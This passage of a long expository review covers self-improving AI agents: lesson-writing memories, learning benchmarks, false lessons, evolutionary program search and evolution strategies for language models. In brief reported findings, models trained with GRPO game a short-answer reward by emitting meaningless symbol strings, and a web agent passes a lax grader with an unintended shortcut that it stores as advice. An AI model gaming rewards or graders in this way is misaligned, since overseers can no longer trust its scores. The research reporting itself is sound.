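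6. Turn off note-taking and test five versions on the 200 test tasks: the starting agent, the agent after round 5, the agent after round 10, the restarted agent, and the round-10 agent with an equally long memory from unrelated work.
7. Repeat the whole experiment 32 times with new task orders.

Sixteen repeats would be enough to detect a 4-point difference between two versions if the standard deviation is 4 points. Checking whether later gains depend on earlier ones needs about twice as many repeats, because it involves comparing two gains and therefore four scores. The experiment would take roughly 64,000 attempts, half of them for testing, not counting the work of building the unrelated memory. To find out what failures alone contribute, the team could repeat the experiment and save notes only from tasks on which all four attempts failed.

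Suppose the starting agent solves 40% of the test tasks, the round-5 agent 48% and the round-10 agent 60%. With the unrelated memory, the round-10 agent solves only 41%, so its gain depends on what the memory contains. The restarted agent solves 47%. The last five rounds therefore added 12 points for the agent that already had the earlier lessons and 7 points for the one that didn't, as we would expect if learning were cumulative. If the restarted agent had solved 52%, the last five rounds would have added 12 points with or without the earlier lessons.

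## Lessons that agents write down after failing

An agent with frozen weights can still learn from a failure if a model describes what went wrong and the harness loads that description into later episodes. Researchers have built many such systems since 2023. They differ mainly in which episodes they draw lessons from, what form the lessons take and which later episodes receive them.

### Three ways to write a lesson

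In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had agents retry the same task after writing about each failure. An evaluator, which can be a test, a simple rule or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. If it failed, a language model reads the transcript, the grade and any earlier reflections, then writes a short account of the mistake and a better plan. For example, if the agent's leap-year code fails a test on the year 1900, the model might write, "I assumed every fourth year is a leap year. Next time, handle century years separately." The harness adds this text to the context of the next attempt, keeping only the last one to three reflections so that the context doesn't overflow.

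The main test used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. The agent had to reflect and start again if it repeated an action more than three times and got the same response each time, or if it took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries it solved 130 of the tasks, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that restarted without reflecting. The agent that didn't reflect stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

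Some of this advantage requires no general insight. Shinn and colleagues point out that a room may have too many drawers and shelves to search in one attempt, and that an agent with reflections can skip the ones it has already searched when it tries again. A more demanding test used questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent received the transcript of its last attempt, and another received the transcript and a reflection. The agent with the reflection scored 8 points higher. But agents that simply retried these questions never solved one they had first got wrong, so plain retrying was an unusually weak baseline.

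ReasoningBank carries lessons from one task to different ones. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The harness searches the bank for earlier tasks similar to the new one and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
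4. A model writes new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice, and the harness adds them to the bank.

The model in the last step gets one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure. Both limit it to three lessons and tell it not to mention particular websites or queries, so that the lessons apply more widely. The harness doesn't delete old lessons. On 684 web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the method raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

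The third method, *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), turns past experience into short procedures called workflows. A workflow for finding a software project's main contributors, for instance, might be to open the project's page, click "Commits", then "Contributors", and read the list. The model replaces details of the original task with placeholders, and the harness adds the workflow to the agent's memory.

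*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) credits this method with a "snowball effect", in which simple workflows become parts of more complex ones. Cumulative learning requires this kind of dependence. But the method learns only from successes, so an agent that has failed every attempt has no workflows and can't pass the test of learning before a first success.

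### Inheritance of what an agent has learned

In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals change through the use and disuse of their organs and pass these changes on. In his best-known example, giraffes stretch to reach high leaves, their necks grow a little longer, and their young inherit the longer necks. Biologists eventually rejected this explanation of adaptation. In the 1880s August Weismann cut off the tails of several generations of mice, and their young still grew full tails. He argued that changes to the body don't reach the cells that produce eggs and sperm.

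Written lessons work much as Lamarck thought inheritance did. The agent acquires a lesson during an episode, in response to a particular problem, and the harness copies the text directly into the starting conditions of the next run. The system therefore has no equivalent of Weismann's barrier, the separation between body cells and germ cells that keeps acquired traits from being inherited.

The Price equation shows exactly how this differs from selection. Suppose one agent runs, writes a note about century years and passes it to its only successor. The agent has no competitors, so its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance term is zero. If the note lowers the share of wrong leap-year patches from 70% to 5%, the entire improvement, a change of −65 points, is in the second term, the average difference between parent and offspring. In the example of the long-tailed birds, that term contained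 the inheritance errors that undid part of the effect of selection.

Lamarck's theory suits Reflexion best, since each attempt inherits from the ones just before it. ReasoningBank is closer to cultural transmission. One episode may receive lessons from a dozen unrelated tasks, much as a cook learns from relatives, books and other cooks. The agent also has to interpret the lessons and may ignore them. Godfrey-Smith's doubt about cultural change applies here, because a result that draws on many sources no longer has a particular parent.

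Selection can still act on the lessons themselves. Lessons in a bank vary, and the harness retrieves some more often than others. If an agent follows a lesson and a model then writes a similar one from the new transcript, the first lesson has in effect reproduced. Lessons that the harness retrieves often can spread this way, whether or not they are true. None of the three methods tests a lesson before storing it, unlike the systems that keep or drop whole versions of an agent based on their scores.

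### Learning games with hidden rules

The most detailed comparison of these methods uses Learn2Play Bench, a set of 20 text games with unfamiliar rules that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. Agents played most games five times in a row and the five hardest games ten times in a row. The researchers repeated each sequence three times from scratch and scaled the scores so that 100 was the best possible result or an estimate of it.

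Learning gain measures improvement by comparing the last two episodes with the first two, or the last three with the first three in the longer games. Each comparison between methods used the same model and varied only how experience was carried forward.

| What carries over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Complete histories of earlier episodes | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
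| Reflexion's lessons | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory's workflows | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| EvoTest's revised prompt and helper program | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |

Compared with the no-memory control in the first row, complete histories added about 16.5 points for both Kimi K3 and Opus 5, although they seem to help Kimi K3 more if you look only at the other rows. Because the rules were new and the weights frozen, most of this gain must have come from what the agents discovered while playing. This is good evidence of learning from experience, though it doesn't establish that later discoveries depended on earlier ones.

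Agents that wrote lessons did not clearly do better than agents that kept complete histories of their attempts. With Opus 5, complete histories and the two lesson-writing methods, Reflexion and ReasoningBank, scored within a point of each other, and results typically varied by 2 to 4 points between trials. With Kimi K3, complete histories did clearly better than ReasoningBank, but not clearly better than Reflexion. Lessons were much cheaper, though. With Opus 5, an episode cost about $3.09 using complete histories and $0.79 using Reflexion.

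The success-only method gained only 0.8 points on average across the three models. The lack of failed attempts may not be the reason, because Agent Workflow Memory also stores sequences of actions instead of general advice, which may suit these games badly. To find out what failures contribute, researchers would have to test one method on the same transcripts with and without the failed ones.

The other rows also differ in several ways at once, because the methods put different amounts of text into the context, call the model at different times and use different amounts of computing for their updates. Li and colleagues suggest that raw histories help because the original evidence is still available when an early conclusion turns out to be wrong. They support this with an example from one run, but say it doesn't establish why the averages differ.

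Learning gain also understates how much fast learners improve. If an agent learned everything in its first episode and then stayed at the same level, its learning gain would be only half of its improvement in a five-episode game and a third in a ten-episode game. With Kimi K3, EvoTest and complete histories both averaged 48.0 over all episodes, even though EvoTest's gain was tiny. EvoTest may have learned early, or its added program may have helped in some other way.

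The choice of harness mattered at least as much as the choice of memory. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in the coding harness OpenCode, where it can look back at earlier feedback, run calculations and check a plan before acting, and 27.1 points in Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents also kept their earlier episodes in the session, so their advantage may come from better use of the same experience.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game without AI tools. The best player of each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, and had an average learning gain of 21.6. But Li and colleagues chose these players for their high scores, while each agent's figure is an average over three trials, so luck inflates the humans' figures more. Across all the students, the average peak was 43.6 and the average gain was 10.4. Only one agent had a peak below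 43.6.

The successful players did seem to explore more. The researchers compared the top three players with agents running Opus 5 on games that stayed the same from one episode to the next. The similarity between consecutive episodes, where 1 means identical actions, averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for humans. Humans followed a drop in score with a new personal best in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for agents, but this difference could easily be chance. The comparison also included agents with no memory, which had no record of their best strategy.

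Agents generally learned more slowly when the visible details of a game changed between episodes. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.9 points per episode when the same version of each game repeated, but by only 2.2 when the version changed. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow at all. Among the methods tested with Opus 5, the gain per episode fell from 3.8 to 2.9 with complete histories and from 3.3 to 2.7 with Reflexion.

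In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to work out the king's tastes. After earlier episodes, an agent running GPT-5 Mini noted that it should always serve the dish at the same position on the menu, and it kept doing so after the menu changed. An agent running Opus 5 worked out five features that the king's preferred dishes shared. This rule still applied to new menus, and the agent repeatedly scored 100 on them.

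### Stronger agents and shuffled tasks

The gains reported for ReasoningBank shrink when the agent is better to begin with. Ye and colleagues tested it with GPT-5-mini and an improved harness, running each condition three times. Without a memory, this agent solved 55.3% of a set of 684 tasks, compared with 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReasoningBank. On the full set of 812 tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised the new agent's success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, which isn't a statistically significant gain (p = 0.23). After three more runs, the gain was about the same size and still wasn't significant (p = 0.07).

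The 4.5-point loss after shuffling is an average over two shuffled orders, in which the success rates with ReasoningBank were 49.8% and 50.7%. Agent Workflow Memory lost a similar amount. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank gained 2 points in the usual order and lost 1 point in a shuffled order.

Shuffling did not hurt on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images, where ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in every task order. The results are strong evidence against assuming that a memory will help, but weaker evidence that memories usually hurt when tasks arrive in random order.

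Ye and colleagues suspected that the model writing the lessons often didn't know enough about the task. They gave it the grading criteria and the errors the website had returned, and told it not to suggest actions the agent couldn't perform. This raised success from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order, but in both orders the agent still did worse than without a memory.

Evidence about retries on the same task is also thin. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) studied agents fixing real bugs in Python programs. Agents given a memory of their failure were less likely to end a retry without changing any code. But almost every retry that changed code already edited a relevant file, and the memory raised the pass rate only slightly. The study had only 52 tasks with failures and would have needed between 106 and 210 to reliably detect a 7-point gain.

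*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted agents on puzzles they had failed, from the same starting position. The harness cleared the history of the failed attempt, kept it, or replaced the summary of it with the agent's own account of what had gone wrong and what to try next. None of these made a detectable difference to how many puzzles the agents completed. In one set of 18 retries per condition, agents repeated the original failure 12 times with the history cleared, 16 times with it kept and 15 times with the written account. A plausible explanation of a failure clearly wasn't enough to prevent agents from repeating it, though there were too few retries to show that the written account made things worse.

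### How a false lesson persists

A grade shows whether an episode succeeded, but not which of its many actions was responsible, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess. Once the model stores its guess as advice, later agents usually see the advice without the transcript behind it.

Sometimes the grade is wrong. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked how much they had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent found no orders and correctly answered "$0.00", but the grader expected "0" and marked the answer as a failure. To explain this failure, the model wrote a lesson about checking whether the customer had other accounts.

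Other false lessons come from successes. One task asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website did not show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's address, estimated the distance with the haversine formula for distances on a sphere, and answered yes. The grader checked only for the word "yes", so the answer passed. The agent then recorded the calculation as a reliable fallback, although the intended method was to use the website's route planner. The earlier such a lesson entered an agent's memory, the more often the harness retrieved it in later map tasks. A retrieved lesson can then lead the agent to write more lessons like it. Because the first one appears by chance, this may also help explain why runs with a memory vary so much.

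*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a similar problem with a robot arm that had to place a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful practice runs, the official success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The robot's memory included advice to make such adjustments, with a note that their exact effect was unproven. With this memory, the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

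Advice to avoid something can be even harder to correct, because an agent that follows it never collects the evidence against it. In one of the Learn2Play games, the player fuses gems to make more valuable ones. An agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade and opal and got worthless slag. Its revised prompt then ruled out two classes of fusions, including some it had never tried, and its score stopped rising. Researchers who study learning in organizations call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once will avoid cold ones too.

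*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a single unlucky failure leads to a bad decision in the next run. It used 256 invented work situations, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. A log of at least 180 earlier runs showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about this failed run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh copy of the model then read the log, the result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

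One more failure should hardly affect the choice of tool. If a tool has worked in 261 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 87.0% to 86.7%. But across 11 models, copies given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Copies given an irrelevant note instead chose it 0.4% of the time, with the same log and the same information about the failure.

Most of the effect came from situations where the log had no information on whether failures were independent, so an agent might reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken. When the log included a statement that each failure was a separate event, the effect fell from about 18 points to 4. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

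Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had happened to work, models that read the lesson chose that tool again only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models that read an irrelevant note. The writing instructions may explain part of the difference between lucky successes and unlucky failures, because after a failure they require ways to prevent it, even if the agent did nothing wrong. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after both outcomes and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, the share of bad choices after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced it less, to 7.5%. The study tested one lesson and one decision at a time, so it doesn't measure how such errors build up as an agent's memory grows.

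A correct lesson can also mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong place. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without a memory. When memory visibly caused a failure on one of these tasks, the agent had most often applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the work. Agents tended to follow a remembered solution without checking whether it fitted the new task.

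### Revising lessons and linking them to the evidence

One remedy for false lessons is to maintain the memory more actively. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model that reflects on the agent's work is shown earlier failures that have been confirmed against reference answers. The system can add, revise, merge and delete lessons. Its accuracy was 80.5% on one set of financial questions and 59.7% on another, compared with 70.0% and 53.6% for a method that only adds lessons. Because the two methods differ in both verification and deletion, the comparison doesn't show which helped more. Agents in ordinary use also seldom have reference answers to check against.

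Another remedy is to keep each lesson attached to the run it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) first examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without one. A language model compared the transcripts and attributed 52% of these failures to the agent following something in the memory. The most common fault was a wrong lesson. According to one such lesson, a task to examine an object under a lamp was complete once the object lay beside the lit lamp, although the original run contradicted this.

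WikiTrace stores three linked layers: a short lesson, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the complete transcript. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is instructed to open a lesson's sources when the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. In the lamp example, the agent could look up the run and see that placing the object there had not finished the task.

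Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks, including simulated households, science experiments and customer service. The average score was 79.5 without a memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons linked to their sources. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points and raised the score on all eight sets, but the size of this gain is uncertain because averages varied by about 2 points between the three trials.

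The links also lowered the agent's failure rate on tasks that it usually solved without a memory, from 6.5% with lessons alone to 4.5% with linked lessons. When the agent ran again without any memory, it failed 9.7% of the same tasks, so ordinary variation accounts for many failures that one might blame on a bad lesson.

Only the agents with links were told to check their lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from this prompt to be careful. These agents opened the sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, and they outperformed agents with lessons alone by more when they did. But the agents chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways.

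WikiTrace wrote its lessons from a fixed set of practice runs, all made without a memory, and added none during the tests, so the experiment covers only one generation of lessons. If a system kept writing lessons, its agents would produce new transcripts while following old lessons. A false lesson could then link to the transcript of a run it had already shaped.

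## Evolutionary search over programs and weights

Agents that write lessons usually store them without testing them, whereas evolutionary program search automatically scores every new program, keeps the good ones and has a language model write variants of them. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, try random changes to a model's weights and move the weights toward the changes that score well. Both methods include selection by design, so we can check them against each of the conditions for evolution.

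### How program search works

Google DeepMind introduced this approach in late 2023 with FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature*. One task was to find large cap sets, sets of grid points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three values for each coordinate, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set had 496.

FunSearch looked for a short function that gives every point a priority, instead of choosing the points directly. A fixed program then added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. The score was the size of the finished set, so a function that reached 450 points ranked above one that reached 400. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points.

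Later systems follow much the same steps:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs any program and returns a score.
2. The system picks one or more programs from its store, usually favoring high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the system discards it if it crashes or gives an invalid result.
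5. The system decides whether to store the new program, then returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop in biological terms. The language model "mutates" the better programs, and the evaluator is the "fitness function".

If the system always copied its top program, all its candidates would soon be versions of one idea, and it could get stuck like the search for a drug dose in Cziko's example. Many systems therefore divide the store into islands, groups of programs that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program then competes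 only with other short programs, which gives an unusual approach time to improve.

People still decide what the system should reward, so in this respect program search is more like selective breeding than natural selection. That decision can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide a search toward valid solutions.

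### What program search has found

FunSearch's best-known successor is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can evolve entire codebases instead of single functions. It uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one to make better suggestions. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

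Some of AlphaEvolve's programs are in everyday use. Google Cloud reports that one of them, a scheduling method, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which shortened the model's training time by 1%. Google made the system available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

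Several open-source systems now work in a similar way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with the same budgets.

These successes show that program search finds useful programs, but they don't show that it needs selection. A strong model might find some of the same programs if someone asked it thousands of times and kept the best answer.

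### Evolved designs and independent samples

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) compares evolutionary search with independent sampling. The paper's system, LIMEN, designs pairs of short programs for training a simulated agent. One program turns the simulator's raw data into the agent's observations, and the other calculates its reward. To score a pair, LIMEN trains agents from scratch, usually three times, and measures how often they complete the task.

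In each evolutionary run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 designs. After the first design, its prompts included a parent design with its score, the best designs so far, and recent failures with their error messages. For comparison, the same model wrote 30 designs independently from the task description alone.

| Task | Average of 30 independent designs | Best evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, medium: put one object next to another | 2.1% | 97% |
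| Grid world, hard: complete a series of steps across several rooms | 0.8% | 76% |
| Four-legged robot: recover from pushes | 21.5% | 55% |
| Robot arm: follow a moving target | 10.9% | 67% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one is an average and the other is a maximum. Suppose that designs are generated independently, and that one in 46 succeeds 97% of the time while the others always fail. The average success rate would be 2.1%, but a batch of 30 would contain a successful design about 48% of the time. A large gap between the average and the best can therefore appear even if no improvements accumulate.

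Jaswal and colleagues also report that the best of the 30 independent designs did far worse than the evolved one on every task. Arithmetic confirms this for the grid worlds. On the medium task, the 30 scores average 2.1% and so add up to 63 points, which means no design can have scored more than about 63%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 24% on the hard task.

With the same number of designs, passing information from one design to the next made a large difference. This is good evidence of accumulation, but it doesn't show that selection was responsible, because the independent designs lacked parents and feedback as well as selection. A model that kept revising its latest design, good or bad, might have done just as well if it could read the scores and error messages. Researchers could test this by keeping the feedback the same and choosing parents at random.

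The result for the hard task also comes from an unusually good run. The best design reached 76% in one of five evolutionary runs and 69% in another, but stayed below 10% in the other three. Independent sampling might have matched those three. On the medium task, all five runs reached at least 87%.

Luck inflated the robots' scores too. When Jaswal and colleagues retrained agents with the winning designs ten times, using the same amount of training each time, average success fell from 67% to 45% for the arm and from 55% to 48% for the four-legged robot.

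Some of the designs seem to build on earlier ones. An early design rewarded the four-legged robot for staying in place only if it was upright. A later design removed this condition, so the robot was also rewarded for returning to its place while still off balance, and success rose from 32% to 55%. But the later design also added new observations, and nobody restarted the search without the early design to see whether the later one depended on it.

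### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s and 1970s, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them for engineering problems. To use one on a language model, a developer makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores all the copies on the same tasks. The original weights then move toward the noise that came with high scores and away from the noise that came with low ones. The estimate of the best direction is

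ĝ = (1/Nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of copies, and εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the noise, and Rᵢ is the score of the copy with weights θ + σεᵢ.

In the earlier example of a single weight with a slope of 2, changing the weight by +0.01 or −0.01 raised or lowered the network's score by 0.02. If we set σ = 0.01 and measure scores relative to the original network's, two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 give an estimate of (0.02 × 1 + (−0.02) × (−1)) / (2 × 0.01) = 2, the correct slope.

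In general, the expected value of ĝ is the slope of a smoothed score, F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], the average score of weights around θ. The probability density of a copy with weights x is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). The slope of this density with respect to θ is the density times (x − θ)/σ², a factor that equals ε/σ because x = θ + σε. The slope of the smoothed score is therefore E[F(θ + σε)ε]/σ, which the formula estimates from N copies.

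Policy gradients use the same calculation, but they vary one model's answers, while evolution strategies vary the model. Evolution strategies don't need backpropagation, which saves memory. They also work when the score changes in sudden jumps.

In practice, developers usually standardize the scores much as GRPO does. If zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which a copy's score exceeds the average, the update is

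θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Each copy gets one score for a simultaneous change to all its weights. If a certain weight has no effect on the task, the update still multiplies its noise by the scores and averages the results. With a finite number of copies, this average is rarely zero. Its variance is about 1/N, so the weight moves a little at random in every update. Over T updates, d such weights move by a total squared distance of about

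α²Td/N

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested this formula on a model with about 4 billion weights, using 30 copies per update and a step size of 0.00075. For 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of √(0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30), or about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, while GRPO moved the model by 1.00 on the same task.

The formula treats every weight as irrelevant, so its accuracy means that almost all the movement was random. Hoy and colleagues calculate that if the score changed linearly with the weights, less than a hundred-millionth of the squared movement in one update would be along the gradient.

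Training can still succeed because the useful movements keep pointing in roughly the same direction. With four times as many updates, they add up to about four times the distance, while the random movements take the weights only twice as far. The random movements also do no harm on the task if they don't affect the score. They closely resemble genetic drift, and a larger population reduces both.

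A larger model may also need smaller noise. A random change to d weights has a typical length of σ√d, so the copies move farther from the original as d grows. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, σ must shrink faster than 1/√d for the update to approach the slope at the original weights. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit.

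### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to train models with billions of weights, which researchers had long assumed was hopeless. Each update used only 30 copies of the model. On the arithmetic game Countdown, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while reinforcement learning with the same number of training examples reached at most 55.1%. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 points with evolution strategies and 21.4 with the best reinforcement-learning method.

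The team also rewarded models for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. Models trained with evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies average the score over many nearby settings of the weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting earns little. They ran each configuration only four times, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

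The large lead of evolution strategies on Countdown shrank in later work. Hoy and colleagues used a newer 4-billion-parameter model, with which evolution strategies scored 78.6% and GRPO scored 74.5%. On three other tasks, evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. It generates each random change to a weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices, instead of drawing a separate random number for every entry. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 13% to 30% on one set of competition problems and from 7% to 33% on another.

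The team also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text better than one trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per update, but took about 180 times as many hours of computing. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reduces the computation needed by scoring one copy per random direction instead of two. With equal training time, this version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

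Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether evolution strategies narrow a model's answers, as reinforcement learning often does. They gave both methods the same amount of compute. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32. The first two columns average three models trained on grade-school mathematics, and the last two show one model trained on harder problems.

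| Training | Grade school, 1 attempt | Grade school, 32 attempts | Harder problems, 1 attempt | Harder problems, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 80.6% | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 50.3% | 79.5% | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.0% | 81.5% | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO did better with one attempt, and evolution strategies did slightly better with 32. Ba and colleagues attribute this partly to variety among the copies. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, one attempt from each has a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two attempts by a single model that succeeds half the time. However, training ends with one model, and their proof that it can keep this advantage depends on conditions that training may not meet.

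The random movement of irrelevant weights may damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) makes this claim in its title. Hoy and colleagues found some support for it when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the model did better with evolution strategies than with GRPO.

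Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept their performance on other tasks, although evolution strategies moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. They could also undo most of the small weight changes without losing much of the improvement. They attribute the earlier report of forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. But they trained each model on only one dataset, so their results don't rule out the gradual losses that Hoy and colleagues saw over several tasks.

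### When one round of selection is enough

The success of evolution strategies may not come from cumulative selection. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made many copies of a pretrained model, often 5,000, each with random changes to its weights, and kept the 50 best. These 50 copies then voted on the answer to each new question. This method, RandOpt, has only one round of selection, but it mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation.

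RandOpt used 50 copies to answer each question, while the reinforcement-learning models in the main comparison answered once. The other methods also improved when all the models could vote over 50 answers. Part of RandOpt's gain was superficial. On a set of grade-school problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

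Gan and Isola found that small changes to a pretrained model's weights are more likely to help when the model is larger. This may explain why 30 copies are enough for an evolution strategy. It also means that achieving many benchmark gains is like opening Cziko's lock when several of the ten keys fit. RandOpt fails on models without pretraining, so building a model's abilities in the first place still seems to require many steps.

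### Whether these systems evolve by selection

RandOpt's copies have no offspring, so its single round of selection only culls them. Program search meets all the conditions for evolution by selection, because the programs vary, those with better scores become parents more often, and new programs resemble their parents. Selection is also cumulative, because each round starts from the programs that earlier rounds kept. Heredity is less clear when a prompt contains many programs and the model combines their ideas.

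Evolution strategies also have cumulative selection, but their form of heredity is unusual. After each update, the software discards all the copies and makes new ones around a single set of weights, so no copy has descendants of its own. The population's average still changes as the Price equation describes. Because the standardized scores average zero, the sum in the update is N times the covariance between score and noise. With α = σ/2, as in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the average moves as if each copy had a relative fitness of 1 + z/2, where z is its standardized score. A copy one standard deviation above the average counts as 1.5 parents, and a copy three below it counts as −0.5. A negative value, which is impossible for an organism's number of offspring, means that the copy pushes the next generation away from itself.

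The edits in program search are not blind, unlike the random changes in evolution strategies. The language model can program, and its input often includes which earlier attempts failed and why, so variation and selection are coupled in Kronfeldner's sense. For anyone who considers blind variation essential to Darwin's theory, program search is closer to an engineer improving prototypes than to Darwinian evolution.

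This kind of search is still evolution under Godfrey-Smith's definition, which doesn't require variation to be blind. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from the edits, and researchers can measure each contribution.

Suppose a parent program scores 60, and the model writes ten variants, of which one scores 70 and nine score 50. Most of the edits lower the score, and the average variant scores 52, so the system improves only because it keeps the best one. A stronger model might write ten variants that average 68, with the best at 70. Eight of the ten points gained would then come from the model's edits and two from selection. Researchers could calculate this split for LIMEN by comparing every new design, including the failed ones, with its parent.

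## Whether agents improve when revised over many rounds

Developers also use this kind of search on agents. The weights stay frozen, and a language model revises the agent's prompt, a skill or the harness. In each round, the agent attempts some tasks, and the model reads the transcripts and scores, then writes a changed version. The new version then attempts tasks too, and if it scores higher, the system keeps it and starts the next round from there.

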